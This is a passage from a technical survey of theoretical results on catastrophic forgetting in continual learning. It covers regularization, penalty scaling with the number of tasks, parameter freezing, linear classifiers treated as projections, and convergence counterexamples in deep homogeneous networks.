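Differences between true parameters describe many benchmarks poorly. In permuted MNIST, for example, each task applies its own permutation to the pixels and keeps the labels, so the tasks differ in their inputs instead. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) models this with two noiseless tasks. The first task's data matrix is arbitrary, and the second's is a copy of it, randomly rotated within a random subspace that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of all dimensions. At $\alpha=0$ the tasks are identical.

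They compute the expected training loss on task 1 after both tasks, for the worst first data matrix of a given rank. This is a mixture of worst case and average, since the adversary picks the data but not the rotation. If $\beta$ is the share of directions that a task leaves undetermined, the result, scaled by the size of the data and of the solution, is

$$\begin{aligned}\alpha\big[2&+\beta(\alpha^3-6\alpha^2+11\alpha-8)+\beta^2(-5\alpha^3+22\alpha^2-30\alpha+12)\\&+\beta^3(5\alpha^3-18\alpha^2+20\alpha-6)\big],\end{aligned}$$

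up to terms of order $1/d$.

| Share of directions a task determines, $1-\beta$ | Forgetting at $\alpha=0.5$ | Forgetting at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In the first three rows, the model forgets more as the second task differs more from the first. In the last row, it forgets most when the tasks have intermediate similarity. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which can be explained with a single example. If task 1 has an input of length 1 with label 1, the rotated input overlaps with it by about $1-\alpha$, so the trained model predicts $1-\alpha$ for the rotated input and has to correct an error of $\alpha$. Correcting it shifts the prediction on task 1 by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The square of this shift peaks at 1/16, so extra parameters alone do not eliminate forgetting.

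The table is also consistent with Evron and colleagues' finding that an angle of 45° is worst for two fixed tasks, though the two seem to conflict. A completely random rotation typically gives an angle of about 45° in two dimensions, but in many dimensions it makes the inputs nearly orthogonal, which is harmless. The angle between "completely different" tasks therefore depends on the size of the model.

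Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on images with only a central square of pixels permuted. A network with 400 hidden units forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. With 20 hidden units on MNIST, or 40 on a harder set of letters, the peak was less pronounced, and fully permuted tasks caused about as much forgetting as partly permuted ones. The pattern fits the formula, though network width is only loosely related to $\beta$.

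### Forgetting against failure to learn

With noisy labels, the obvious remedy is to stop the learner from fitting each task exactly. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, work out what this costs for two tasks. The learner fits task 1 by least squares to get $w_1$, then chooses

$$w_2 = \arg\min_w\ \tfrac1n\|X_2w-y_2\|^2+\mu\|w-w_1\|^2.$$

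This is ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises every direction equally. Li and colleagues assume fixed inputs, random label noise and the same true parameters $w^\star$ for both tasks. They also assume that the covariance matrices $X_1^\top X_1/n$ and $X_2^\top X_2/n$ commute, so the two tasks share principal directions and differ only in how much their inputs vary along each one.

They split the total excess error on the two tasks into forgetting and *intransigence*, or failure to learn, which is the excess error that each task has right after its own training. In a direction where the covariances have eigenvalues $a>0$ for task 1 and $b$ for task 2, expected forgetting is

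$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{b\,(a-b-2\mu)}{(b+\mu)^2},$$

and task 2's contribution to the failure to learn is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{b\,(b+\mu^2/a)}{(b+\mu)^2}.$$

If the task 1 data contain no information about the direction, the penalty holds the parameter near zero, which adds a bias of $\mu^2b\,(w_j^\star)^2/(b+\mu)^2$, where $w_j^\star$ is the component of $w^\star$ in that direction. The full risk bound sums these terms over all directions, along with the estimation noise of each task.

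Without a penalty, forgetting in a direction is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(a/b-1)$. It is large when task 1 depends heavily on a direction that task 2 barely covers, because the learner replaces a good estimate with a noisy one. With $n=1000$, $\sigma^2=1$, $a=1$ and $b=0.001$, forgetting in that direction is 0.999, even though both tasks have the same true parameters. A penalty of $\mu=0.01$ reduces it to 0.008, but adds bias in directions that only task 2 covers. If such a direction has $b=0.01$ and a true parameter of 1, the bias is 0.0025, so the penalty is clearly worthwhile in this example.

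Sometimes no value of $\mu$ works. Li and colleagues give an example with two directions, in which task 1 has eigenvalues 1 and $1/n^2$ and task 2 has $1/n$ for both. Keeping the good estimate in the first direction requires $\mu$ well above $1/n$, while replacing the useless one in the second requires $\mu$ well below it. For large $n$ the total is roughly

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(1/n)^2+\mu^2}{(1/n+\mu)^2},$$

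which is never less than $\sigma^2/2$. Training on both datasets together would have an excess error of only $2\sigma^2/n$.

Simulations with 200 parameters show the same progression. When the two tasks measured similar directions, learning without a penalty performed about as well as joint training. When the tasks were moderately different, only learning with a tuned penalty did, and when they were very different, neither method did.

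### A separate penalty for each direction

The failing example needs a strong penalty in one direction and a weak one in the other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, derive the best choice for any number of tasks, again with fixed inputs, shared true parameters and commuting covariances. They also assume that the tasks together determine every parameter. Let $\gamma_j^{(s)}$ be task $s$'s eigenvalue in direction $j$, $n_s$ its number of examples and $w_j^\star$ the true parameter in that direction. The best penalty at task $t$ is

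$$\mu_j^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n_t}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{(w_j^\star)^2}+\sum_{s<t}n_s\gamma_j^{(s)}\Big).$$

The sum measures how much information the earlier tasks supplied about direction $j$, so the learner resists change where it already knows a lot. The expected squared error in the parameters becomes

$$\sum_j\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/(w_j^\star)^2+\sum_{s\le t}n_s\gamma_j^{(s)}}.$$

The continual learner's error never rises as tasks arrive, and it doesn't depend on their order. The error of least squares on the pooled data has the same formula without the term $\sigma^2/(w_j^\star)^2$, so the continual learner does slightly better. Computing that term requires knowing the true parameters, and the practical version of the method drops it.

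This works because the squared loss of task 1 equals a constant plus $(w-w_1)^\top X_1^\top X_1(w-w_1)$, where $w_1$ minimises that loss. A learner that uses the quadratic term as its penalty therefore minimises the sum of both tasks' losses, as if it had kept task 1's data. In the two-direction example above, this reduces the excess error from at least $\sigma^2/2$ to $2\sigma^2/n$.

The drawback is memory use, since in general the learner has to store a $d\times d$ matrix, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a popular method for neural networks, uses a similar penalty but usually stores only the diagonal of its matrix. With equal sample sizes, Zhao and colleagues' practical rule coincides with one setting of an online version of EWC.

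They also prove that exact fitting in the overparameterised case leaves an error of at least $\sigma^2$ divided by the current task's largest eigenvalue, regardless of how much was learned from earlier tasks. In simulations with 20 tasks, 200 parameters and 150 examples per task, the error of exact fitting stayed nearly constant. A uniform penalty reduced the error steadily when all tasks had the same input distribution, but hardly at all when the distributions differed. The matrix penalty approached the pooled solution in both cases, although the sampled covariances did not commute.

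### How a fixed penalty should grow with the number of tasks

A uniform penalty needs no extra matrix and often performs well in practice, but it requires choosing a strength. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, find the best fixed strength when the number of tasks $T$ is known in advance. Their learner minimises $\|X_tw-y_t\|^2+\lambda d\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$. They assume inputs with independent entries, here of variance 1, and let $n$ and $d$ grow to infinity with a fixed ratio $\phi\le1$.

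Their general formula covers arbitrary true parameters for each task. If all tasks share one truth $w^\star$ and the learner starts at zero, it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}\,G_T = a^T\|w^\star\|^2+\sigma^2c\,\frac{1-a^T}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the share of the squared error that survives each task and $c\sigma^2$ is the noise that each task adds. With $S=\sqrt{\lambda^2+2\lambda(1+\phi)+(1-\phi)^2}$,

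$$a=\frac12\Big(1-\phi+\frac{\lambda(1+\phi)+(1-\phi)^2}{S}\Big),\qquad c=\frac12\Big(\frac{1+\phi+\lambda}{S}-1\Big).$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $a$ becomes $1-\phi$ and the formula agrees with Lin and colleagues' result. The error then settles at $\sigma^2/(1-\phi)$, and more tasks do not reduce it further.

For a strong penalty, $a\approx1-2\phi/\lambda$ and $c\approx\phi/\lambda^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,G_T\approx\|w^\star\|^2e^{-2\phi T/\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

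Raising $\lambda$ lowers the noise floor but slows learning. Setting the derivative to zero, and ignoring the small noise correction that decays with $T$, gives

$$\lambda^\star\approx\frac{2\phi T}{\ln\!\big(4\phi T\|w^\star\|^2/\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The best fixed penalty therefore grows as $T/\ln T$. Karpel and colleagues prove that this formula holds to any relative accuracy once $T is large enough. They also cover true parameters drawn independently from one distribution with mean $w^\star$ and total variance $V$, where $\sigma^2+(1+\phi)V$ replaces $\sigma^2$. When there is no noise and all tasks share the same true parameters, the best penalty goes to zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that exact fitting is already rate-optimal for noiseless tasks in random order.

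The gains can be large. For $\phi=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=\|w^\star\|^2=1$, exact fitting settles at an error of 2, twice that of an untrained model. Minimising the exact formula numerically gives these values:

| Tasks | Best $\lambda$ | Error at best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.0043 |

Karpel and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty on a short sequence and scaling it up in proportion to the number of tasks, for example multiplying the best value for 10 tasks by 100 for a run of 1,000. They leave out the logarithm because other quantities inside it may dominate in practice. In the example above, the best penalty grows only 50-fold, so multiplying by 100 overshoots and gives an error of 0.024, more than five times the minimum. Keeping the logarithm works better with this much noise, since scaling by $T/\ln T$ with no constants multiplies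 the penalty by 33 and gives an error of 0.0057.

They checked the scaling on synthetic data with 50 parameters and 30 examples per task, and then on MNIST. The MNIST task was to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 500 training images and 200 test images. Each training label had a 20% chance of being flipped. Over five random seeds, the best penalty grew roughly as $T/\ln T$ for both a linear model and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, but its exact value did not match the formula. Removing correlations between pixels eliminated most of the mismatch for the linear model. Because every task used the same images and only the labels changed, the experiment tests how well a penalty averages out noise, but not how well it protects old tasks when the inputs change.

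*Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) extends the result to early stopping, which takes less computation than minimising a penalised loss. If the learner takes $N$ gradient steps per task, the best fixed step size shrinks as $\ln T/(NT)$, and the resulting error matches that of the best uniform penalty up to a term of order $1/T$. The theorem also covers tasks with more examples than parameters. In MNIST experiments with 10 steps per task, the best step size again followed $\ln T/T$ for a linear model and a network with 200 hidden units.

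They also show that, with a single truth, a uniform penalty is the best diagonal one only if every coordinate of the true parameters is equally far from the starting point. If only a few coordinates differ from the starting point, a uniform penalty can be worse by an unlimited factor, although choosing the better penalty requires knowing which coordinates those are. The scaling law can fail when the truth changes in a regular pattern. If the true parameters oscillate like a sine wave, the best step size stays above zero no matter how many tasks arrive. Karpel and Soudry also change the criterion here, judging the model only on tasks at the same phase as the latest one, which favours a learner that keeps up with the change.

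All of these scaling results need uncorrelated inputs, or a step that removes the correlations. Zhao, Su and Yang (2025) drop this requirement in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression*, for a uniform penalty whose strength may vary from task to task. They let the covariances differ between tasks as long as they commute, and derive the exact limiting error for a fixed number of tasks that share the same true coefficients. They use this result to compute how the error on old tasks changes and how much old tasks help with new ones, but they do not derive a scaling law for the penalty.

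### Freezing part of the model

A learner can forbid some parameter changes instead of penalising all of them. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) compares training all parameters with freezing a shared part after task 1 and training only the rest on task 2. The analysis covers two tasks and, like that of Lin and colleagues, uses Gaussian inputs and noise.

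When the shared part is frozen, any mismatch between it and task 2 acts as extra label noise for the $m$ trainable parameters. If $m$ is only slightly larger than $n$, fitting this noise takes large weights and damages task 1. If $m$ is very large, task 2 does little to correct the errors that task 1 left behind. Forgetting is lowest at

$$m=\frac{n+1}{1-\sqrt{\eta/\xi}},$$

provided that $\xi>\eta>0$. Here $\eta$ combines the label noise with the error in the frozen part, and $\xi$ is the error that task 1 left in the trainable part minus the squared distance between the two tasks' true values there. If $\xi$ is four times $\eta$, the best number of trainable parameters is $2(n+1)$. A learner can't compute this in practice, because both quantities depend on the unknown truth. The qualitative result is that freezing forgets less than full training when the tasks' true parameters are close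 together.

He and colleagues tested this with a residual network, a common type of image classifier. The figures are the average loss of accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points, over three runs.

| Benchmark | Full training | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-100 with shared classes | 22.5 | 20.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| CUB-200 with corrupted images | 23.2 | 24.0 |
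| Permuted MNIST | 30.8 | 29.2 |

Freezing helped more when the tasks shared classes and slightly hurt when corruption made them less alike, as the theory predicts. Permuted MNIST fits the theory less well, because freezing reduced forgetting by 1.6 points even though the tasks have very different inputs. A hybrid method changes the number of trainable blocks according to how well the new task's gradient aligns with the previous one, and it had the highest average accuracy on all five benchmarks. On standard CIFAR-100 it reached 47.2%, compared with 43.4% for freezing and 42.3% for full training. It forgot slightly more there than the partly frozen network, so its advantage came from learning the new tasks better.

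## Classification and deep networks

A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so each task leaves it more freedom than exact fitting would. Label an image $y=+1$ if it shows a pedestrian and $y=-1$ if it doesn't, and let a linear detector predict the sign of $x^\top w$. The product $y\,x^\top w$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, prove that training with a vanishing penalty for moving is again a projection, this time onto the set

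$$\mathcal{W}_m=\{w:\ y\,x^\top w\ge 1\ \text{for every example }(x,y)\text{ of task }m\}.$$

Each example confines $w$ to a half-space, so the set is convex. Joint separability, the counterpart of joint realizability, requires some $w$ to lie in all the sets. Here $w^\star$ is the shortest such vector.

### Why a vanishing penalty gives a projection

At each step the learner minimises the exponential loss $\sum e^{-y\,x^\top w}$ plus the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$. On separable data the loss alone has no minimum, because scaling up a $w$ that classifies every example correctly always lowers it. With a small penalty, the parameters grow to a length of order $\ln(1/\lambda)$, so we write $w=\ln(1/\lambda)\,v$. An example with margin $a$ under $v$ then contributes $e^{-a\ln(1/\lambda)}=\lambda^a$ to the loss, and the penalty becomes $\frac\lambda2\ln^2(1/\lambda)\,\|v-v_{t-1}\|^2$.

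If every margin is at least 1, the loss is at most of order $\lambda$ and the penalty dominates. If some margin $a$ is below 1, its loss term $\lambda^a$ grows without bound relative to the penalty as $\lambda$ goes to zero. In the limit, the learner therefore changes the weights as little as possible while bringing every margin to at least 1. For a task with one example, it does nothing if the margin is already at least 1, and otherwise adds the smallest multiple of $y\,x$ that raises the margin to 1.

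Convergence is slow as the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks. The relative error in Evron and colleagues' theorem after $t$ tasks is of order $t\ln\ln(1/\lambda)/\ln(1/\lambda)$, which is about $0.19\,t$ at $\lambda=10^{-6}$, ignoring constants. One of their simulations starts from a penalty of $10^{-4096}$. So for a long sequence of tasks, the projection picture applies to penalties much weaker than anyone would use.

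### Exponential bounds for linear classifiers

Here, a task's forgetting is the largest squared hinge loss, $(\max\{0,\,1-y\,x^\top w\})^2$, over its training examples. If it is below 1, the model classifies all of them correctly. Let $R$ now be the length of the longest input, and let $Q=R^2\|w^\star\|^2$. The best margin that a unit-length classifier can achieve on all the data is $1/\|w^\star\|$, so $Q=100$ means that this margin is a tenth of $R$.

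In regression, a model can fit every task almost perfectly and still be far from $w^\star$. For separable classification that can't happen, because adding a multiple of $w^\star$ repairs all violations together. If the worst margin is $1-h$, then $w+h\,w^\star$ has margins of at least 1 everywhere, so $w$ is within $h\|w^\star\|$ of a joint solution. And $h$ is at most $R$ times the distance from $w$ to the violated task's set. With $\mathcal{W}^\star$ for the set of joint solutions and $d(w,\cdot)$ for distance, this gives

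$$d(w,\mathcal{W}^\star)^2\le Q\,\max_m d(w,\mathcal{W}_m)^2.$$

A random draw picks the furthest task with probability $1/T$, so each step removes on average at least a fraction $1/(TQ)$ of the squared distance, which gives exponential decay. The lemma in the 2023 paper has $4Q$ in place of $Q$, so the resulting exponents are somewhat conservative. The last column below uses $Q=100$ and, in every row but the first, ten tasks.

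| Order | Bound on the worst task's forgetting | Steps until the bound is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, two tasks | $Q\,e^{-k/(4Q)}$ | 1,800 |
| Cyclic, three or more | $4Q\,e^{-k/(16T^2Q)}$ | 960,000 |
| Random with replacement (expected value) | $Q\,e^{-k/(4TQ)}$ | 18,000 |

These rates slow down as $Q$ grows, and the random one also slows with the number of tasks. A universal rate needs a different argument. In 2023 a $1/k$ rate for random orders covered only parameters averaged over the run. The October 2026 proof by Schliserman and Koren comes close to that rate for the last iterate. In hinge-loss terms, it bounds expected forgetting, averaged over past steps, by

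$$\frac{258\,Q\,\ln^2(ek)}{k}.$$

For $Q=100$, the universal bound takes about 7.3 million steps to fall below 1, so the exponential bound is much tighter with ten tasks. The universal bound becomes the tighter of the two only at around 4,000 tasks, but it still holds when the tasks come from an infinite collection, where the exponential bound gives no information.

An arbitrary task order can still cause severe forgetting. Evron and colleagues place single-example tasks round a circle, all with label +1 and inputs of length 1 that rise only 0.1 above a plane. The joint solution points straight up and has length 10. When a learner visits very many such tasks in order round the circle, its weight vector keeps moving towards the newest input and rises slowly. Calculating the updates shows that one lap leaves about half of the tasks misclassified, with an average squared hinge loss of about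 12, compared with 1 for an untrained model. The worst task's loss peaks at about 98 after two and a half laps, just under the maximum possible value, $Q=100$.

### Where classification differs from regression

A regression learner that starts at zero and converges to a joint solution always reaches $w^\star$, the shortest joint solution. A classifier stops as soon as it enters the last set, so it may end at a longer solution. Evron and colleagues show that this solution is at most twice as long as $w^\star$, so its margin, after scaling to unit length, is at least half the best possible.

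Changing the penalty over time can undo this. If each penalty is the square of the previous one ($\lambda, \lambda^2, \lambda^4, \ldots$), the learner in effect halves its old parameters before every projection. In one example with two alternating tasks and $\|w^\star\|=10$, it settles at a distance of 98% of $\|w^\star\|$ from the joint solutions. Milder schedules, such as multiplying the penalty by a constant, make no difference in the limit.

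The matrix penalty that protects old regression tasks also loses its guarantee in classification. Changes that put old examples further past their margins are harmless, but the matrix penalises them as well as harmful changes. If task 1 consists of two orthogonal examples of equal length in two dimensions, the matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the penalty is uniform and forgetting is still possible.

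### Gradient descent without a penalty

In practice, people usually train on each task for a fixed number of steps and then move to the next. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) study this case in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, with $K$ gradient steps per task on the logistic loss and no penalty. When jointly separable tasks repeat in a cycle, the parameters after $t$ steps of the sequence are $\ln(t)\,w^\star$ plus a bounded remainder. Their direction therefore converges to that of $w^\star$, the classifier with the largest margin on all the data.

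This result is better than the vanishing-penalty learner's, which is a little surprising because gradient descent on any one task moves toward the maximum margin for that task alone. It probably happens because the gradients shrink along with the loss. Eventually a whole cycle changes the parameters so little that the order of the tasks hardly matters, and the learner behaves as if it were training on all of them together.

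The theorem keeps movements small from the start by limiting the learning rate. For ten tasks, ten steps per task, a best margin of 0.1 and a largest singular value of 5 for the combined data, the rate must be below about $3\times10^{-6}$. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover larger rates. For random orders, the maximum rate doesn't depend on $T$ or $K$ and is about 50 times higher in this example. The parameters again converge in direction to $w^\star$ with probability 1, but the result doesn't bound how fast.

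They also measure forgetting, the rise in each task's loss between its own training and the end of the same cycle. After $J$ cycles, forgetting is at most of order $\ln^4J/J^2$. The bound involves the products $x_i^\top x_j$ between examples of different tasks, with each input multiplied by its label. Training on example $j$ raises the margin of example $i$ if the product is positive and lowers it if the product is negative. If no product is negative, training on later tasks cannot raise the loss on earlier ones, so forgetting is zero or negative. In a simulation with six points, forgetting was positive in every cycle when the points were divided into two conflicting tasks, and negative in every cycle when the tasks were better aligned. It approached zero in both cases.

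When no classifier separates all the data, the joint loss has a single minimiser, and a learner that trains on the tasks in cyclic order approaches it. The squared distance to the minimiser falls as $\ln^2J/J^2$, provided the learning rate shrinks as the planned number of cycles $J$ grows. This fits with the earlier result that a fixed penalty leaves a permanent bias towards the most recent task.

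### Deep networks and non-convex sets

In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (June 2026), Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues extend the projection result to homogeneous models, whose output is multiplied by $c^r$ when all the parameters $\Theta$ are multiplied by $c>0$. A network with $L$ layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms has $r=L$, because each layer contributes one factor of $c$.

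The rescaling argument for linear classifiers still works if the parameters have length of order $(\ln(1/\lambda))^{1/r}$, since the output then grows as $\ln(1/\lambda)$, as before. In the limit, training on task $m$ moves the rescaled parameters to a nearest point of

$$\mathcal{C}_m=\{\Theta:\ y\,f(x;\Theta)\ge1\ \text{for every example of task }m\}.$$

The result covers networks that learn new features, because all layers can change and the width can be finite. The proof assumes that the learner finds a global minimum of the penalised loss on every task, but gradient descent on a deep network may not find one.

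The sets $\mathcal{C}_m$ are generally not convex. For instance, with the model $f(x;w_1,w_2)=(w_1^2-w_2^2)\,x$ and a single training example with $x=2$ and label +1, the solutions form two separate regions, one with $w_1$ positive and one with $w_1$ negative. The solutions nearest the origin are (0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0), which are equally close, so training from the origin has two possible outcomes. A tiny change in the starting point can change which one training reaches. Without convexity, a projection can also move the parameters further from the joint solutions.

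### Two tasks that the model never learns together

The counterexample in the same paper has four parameters and the model

$$f(x;u,v)=(u_1^2-v_1^2)\,x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)\,x_2.$$

Task 1 has the single input $(\tfrac19,1)$ and task 2 the single input $(\tfrac19,-1)$, both with label +1. (The paper shifts these inputs by less than 0.01, which barely affects the numbers.) Adding the two margin conditions gives $\tfrac29(u_1^2-v_1^2)\ge2$, so every joint solution has $|u_1|\ge3$. With all other parameters at zero, $u_1=3$ solves both tasks, $u_2=1$ solves task 1, and $v_2=1$ solves task 2. The two single-task solutions are much closer to the origin than any joint solution.

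| Step | Task | $u_1$, $v_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_2$ | Output on task 1 | Output on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.12 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0.84 | 1.30 | −1 | 1 |

The parameters $u_1$ and $v_1$ never leave zero. Moving $v_1$ would lower the output on both tasks. Moving $u_1$ from 0 to $p$ would raise the output on both, but only by $p^2/9$. If a step moves $u_1$ by $p$ and the useful second-coordinate parameter ($u_2$ for task 1, $v_2$ for task 2) by $q$, then moving only the second-coordinate parameter, by $\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$, covers the same distance and replaces the $p^2/9$ gained from $u_1$ with at least $p^2$. The margin then exceeds 1, so a slightly shorter step would have been enough. The nearest solution therefore always has $u_1=0$.

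Repeating the tasks doesn't help, because each switch between them only flips $u_2^2-v_2^2$ between 1 and −1. A random order fails too, because when it draws the same task twice in a row, the second step does nothing. From the first step on, the task not trained most recently always has an output of −1, which is a wrong prediction with hinge loss 2. The parameters stay at a distance of at least 3 from any joint solution (the theorem, which allows for the shifted inputs, guarantees 2). The steps still get shorter, as $u_2$ and $v_2$ grow together and the two solution sets draw closer without meeting, so someone who monitored only the size of the updates would think that training was settling down.

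In a linear model, alternating between two jointly separable tasks always leads to a joint solution, so non-convexity alone causes this failure. Regression with both labels equal to 1 fails with the same sequence of parameters, because each projection lands exactly on a margin of 1.

The failure depends on $u_1$ starting at exactly zero. From any other value, each projection that corrects a violation multiplies $u_1$ by $1/(1-\mu/9)$, where $\mu$ is a positive number that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{2t}$, slowly enough that the product of these factors grows until the learner escapes. If $u_1$ starts at 0.1, the learner classifies both tasks correctly after roughly 400 alternating steps. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues argue that a similar failure can occur from random starting points in a bounded region if the first input coordinate is small enough. In this model, a smaller coordinate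 seems to delay the escape without preventing it. An adversary who knows $k$ can still delay the escape past step $k$, but only by using a joint solution whose length grows with $k$.

### Convergence from a nearby start

Since convergence from everywhere is impossible, the paper proves convergence from close by. Let $G$ bound how fast the output on any example changes as the parameters change, let $\beta$ bound how fast its gradient changes, and let $\Theta^\star$ be a joint solution. With $\rho=G\|\Theta^\star\|/r$, the distance $D_k$ to the set of joint solutions after $k$ steps satisfies

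$$\mathbb{E}D_k\le e^{-k/(4T\rho^2)}D_0\ \text{(random)},\qquad D_k\le e^{-k/(4T^2\rho^2)}D_0\ \text{(cyclic)},$$

where the cyclic bound holds after whole cycles. The worst hinge loss on any task is at most $G$ times this distance. For a linear model, $r=1$ and $G=R$, so $\rho^2$ equals $R^2\|\Theta^\star\|^2$ and the exponents have the same form as the linear ones.

The learner has to start within a distance $\delta$ of $\Theta^\star$, where

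$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon\,r}{\beta\,\|\Theta^\star\|},\qquad \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{T-1}}=1+\frac{1}{2(T-1)\rho^2}.$$

When there are many tasks, $\varepsilon$ is about $1/(2(T-1)^2\rho^2)$, so the radius shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of tasks. In the four-parameter example, $\rho$ is about 1 near the solution with $u_1=3$ and $\beta$ is 2, which gives a radius of about 0.1. The untrained model starts at distance 3. With ten tasks and the same constants, the radius would be 56 times smaller.

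The theorem covers smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, but not the ordinary ReLU. Its constants also have to be local, because the gradient of a homogeneous model with $r>1$ grows without limit as the parameters grow. A similar theorem for regression also requires every label to be nonzero.

Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues use the ratio $r/G$ to explain why deeper networks tend to forget more. Each added layer raises $r$ by one, but $G$ typically grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the ratio falls and the guaranteed rate gets worse. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the exponent also contains $\|\Theta^\star\|$. In a chain of $L$ single weights whose product is the output, each equal to 1 at the solution, $G$ and $\|\Theta^\star\|$ are both $\sqrt L$ and $r$ is $L$, so $\rho$ is 1 at any depth. Depth weakens the guarantee only when it makes the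 output more sensitive than it is in this chain. Even then, a weaker upper bound doesn't by itself show that a network forgets more.

### Do pretrained models start close enough?

The practical case for a local theorem is that people now mostly fine-tune large pretrained models. These models often have low loss on new tasks before training on them. The paper infers from this that they start near a joint solution, but it proves only the converse, that parameters near a joint solution have low loss.

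Homogeneity supplies part of the missing direction. If a model gives every example of every task a margin of at least $1-h$, with $h<1$, then multiplying all its parameters by $(1-h)^{-1/r}$ produces a joint solution at a distance of about $h\|\Theta\|/r$. With ten tasks, this argument places the model inside the guaranteed radius only if $h$ is at most about 0.012 when $r=2$, and about half that for a deep network. The pretrained model would therefore already have to classify every training example of all ten tasks correctly, with a margin close to 1. A low average loss is a much weaker condition, and a single misclassified image among thousands breaks the argument.

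The projection result also describes rescaled parameters, divided by $(\ln(1/\lambda))^{1/r}$. This divisor grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, so fixed pretrained weights approach the origin after rescaling, and the counterexample starts at the origin. The paper addresses this by letting the starting weights grow as $\lambda$ shrinks, as they might if pretraining used weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) of the same order as $\lambda$. Whether this condition holds depends on how the model was pretrained, and a low initial loss doesn't establish it.

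Experiments that perturb pretrained weights give the idea some support. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random perturbations to the weights of pretrained models. In large, well-pretrained models, a substantial fraction of the perturbations improved performance on a given task, while in small models very few did. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found improvements that held up on unseen problems in 12 of 18 models. On average, 20% of the 20 perturbations tested on unseen problems still helped.

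However, these improvements are on one task at a time, and the perturbations that help with different tasks may well be incompatible. In the four-parameter example, each task has a solution at distance 1 from the start, but the nearest joint solution is at distance 3. I expect pretraining to help in practice, but neither experiment measures the distance to a joint solution, so we can't yet use the theorem to explain why.

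### Drift of internal representations

Forgetting can also take place inside a network. If the last layer changes but the features beneath it stay useful, retraining a linear classifier on top restores the old performance. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, therefore measure drift only after the best linear correction. Let $h(x)$ be a layer's output right after the network learns a task and $h'(x)$ its output some tasks later. Their measure is

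$$D=\min_A\max_x\|h(x)-A\,h'(x)\|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all matrices and $x$ over the old task's training inputs. If $S$ is the length of the longest original feature vector $h(x)$, they prove that

$$D\le\mu c\,S\,\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the uncorrected drift of the layer below, relative to the size of its features. The constants $\mu$ and $c$, both at least 1, describe how much signal the weights and activations lose. The proof assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's later weight matrix back into the earlier one. This assumption held closely in tests on three kinds of network.

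If we also assume that $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of later tasks, the bound rises to a peak and then settles at $\mu cS$. By this formula the peak is about 1.21 times the final level, although the paper gives 1.35. Kim and colleagues interpret the two phases as forgetting followed by saturation, but the plateau is no stronger than the trivial limit $D \le S$, which follows from setting $A=0$. The bound is informative only early on, while $\omega$ is below 1.

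Another theorem gives a lower bound on when the peak can occur. Suppose training on one task changes each weight matrix by a relative amount of at most $\gamma m^{-b}$, where $m$ is the network's width and $\gamma$ and $b$ are positive constants. Then the bound is earlier for higher layers and later for wider networks.

Experiments with a nine-block residual network showed the same pattern. The network learned 50 tasks from CIFAR-100 or a reduced version of ImageNet, and a linear classifier trained on its features tested how well they still served the first task. Accuracy on that task fell over roughly the next ten tasks and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, it levelled off sooner in higher layers and later in wider networks, and the total loss of accuracy rose almost linearly with $S$. The plateau in the bound is trivial, so its agreement with these results does little to explain why real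 features stop drifting.

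## Guarantees from algorithmic stability

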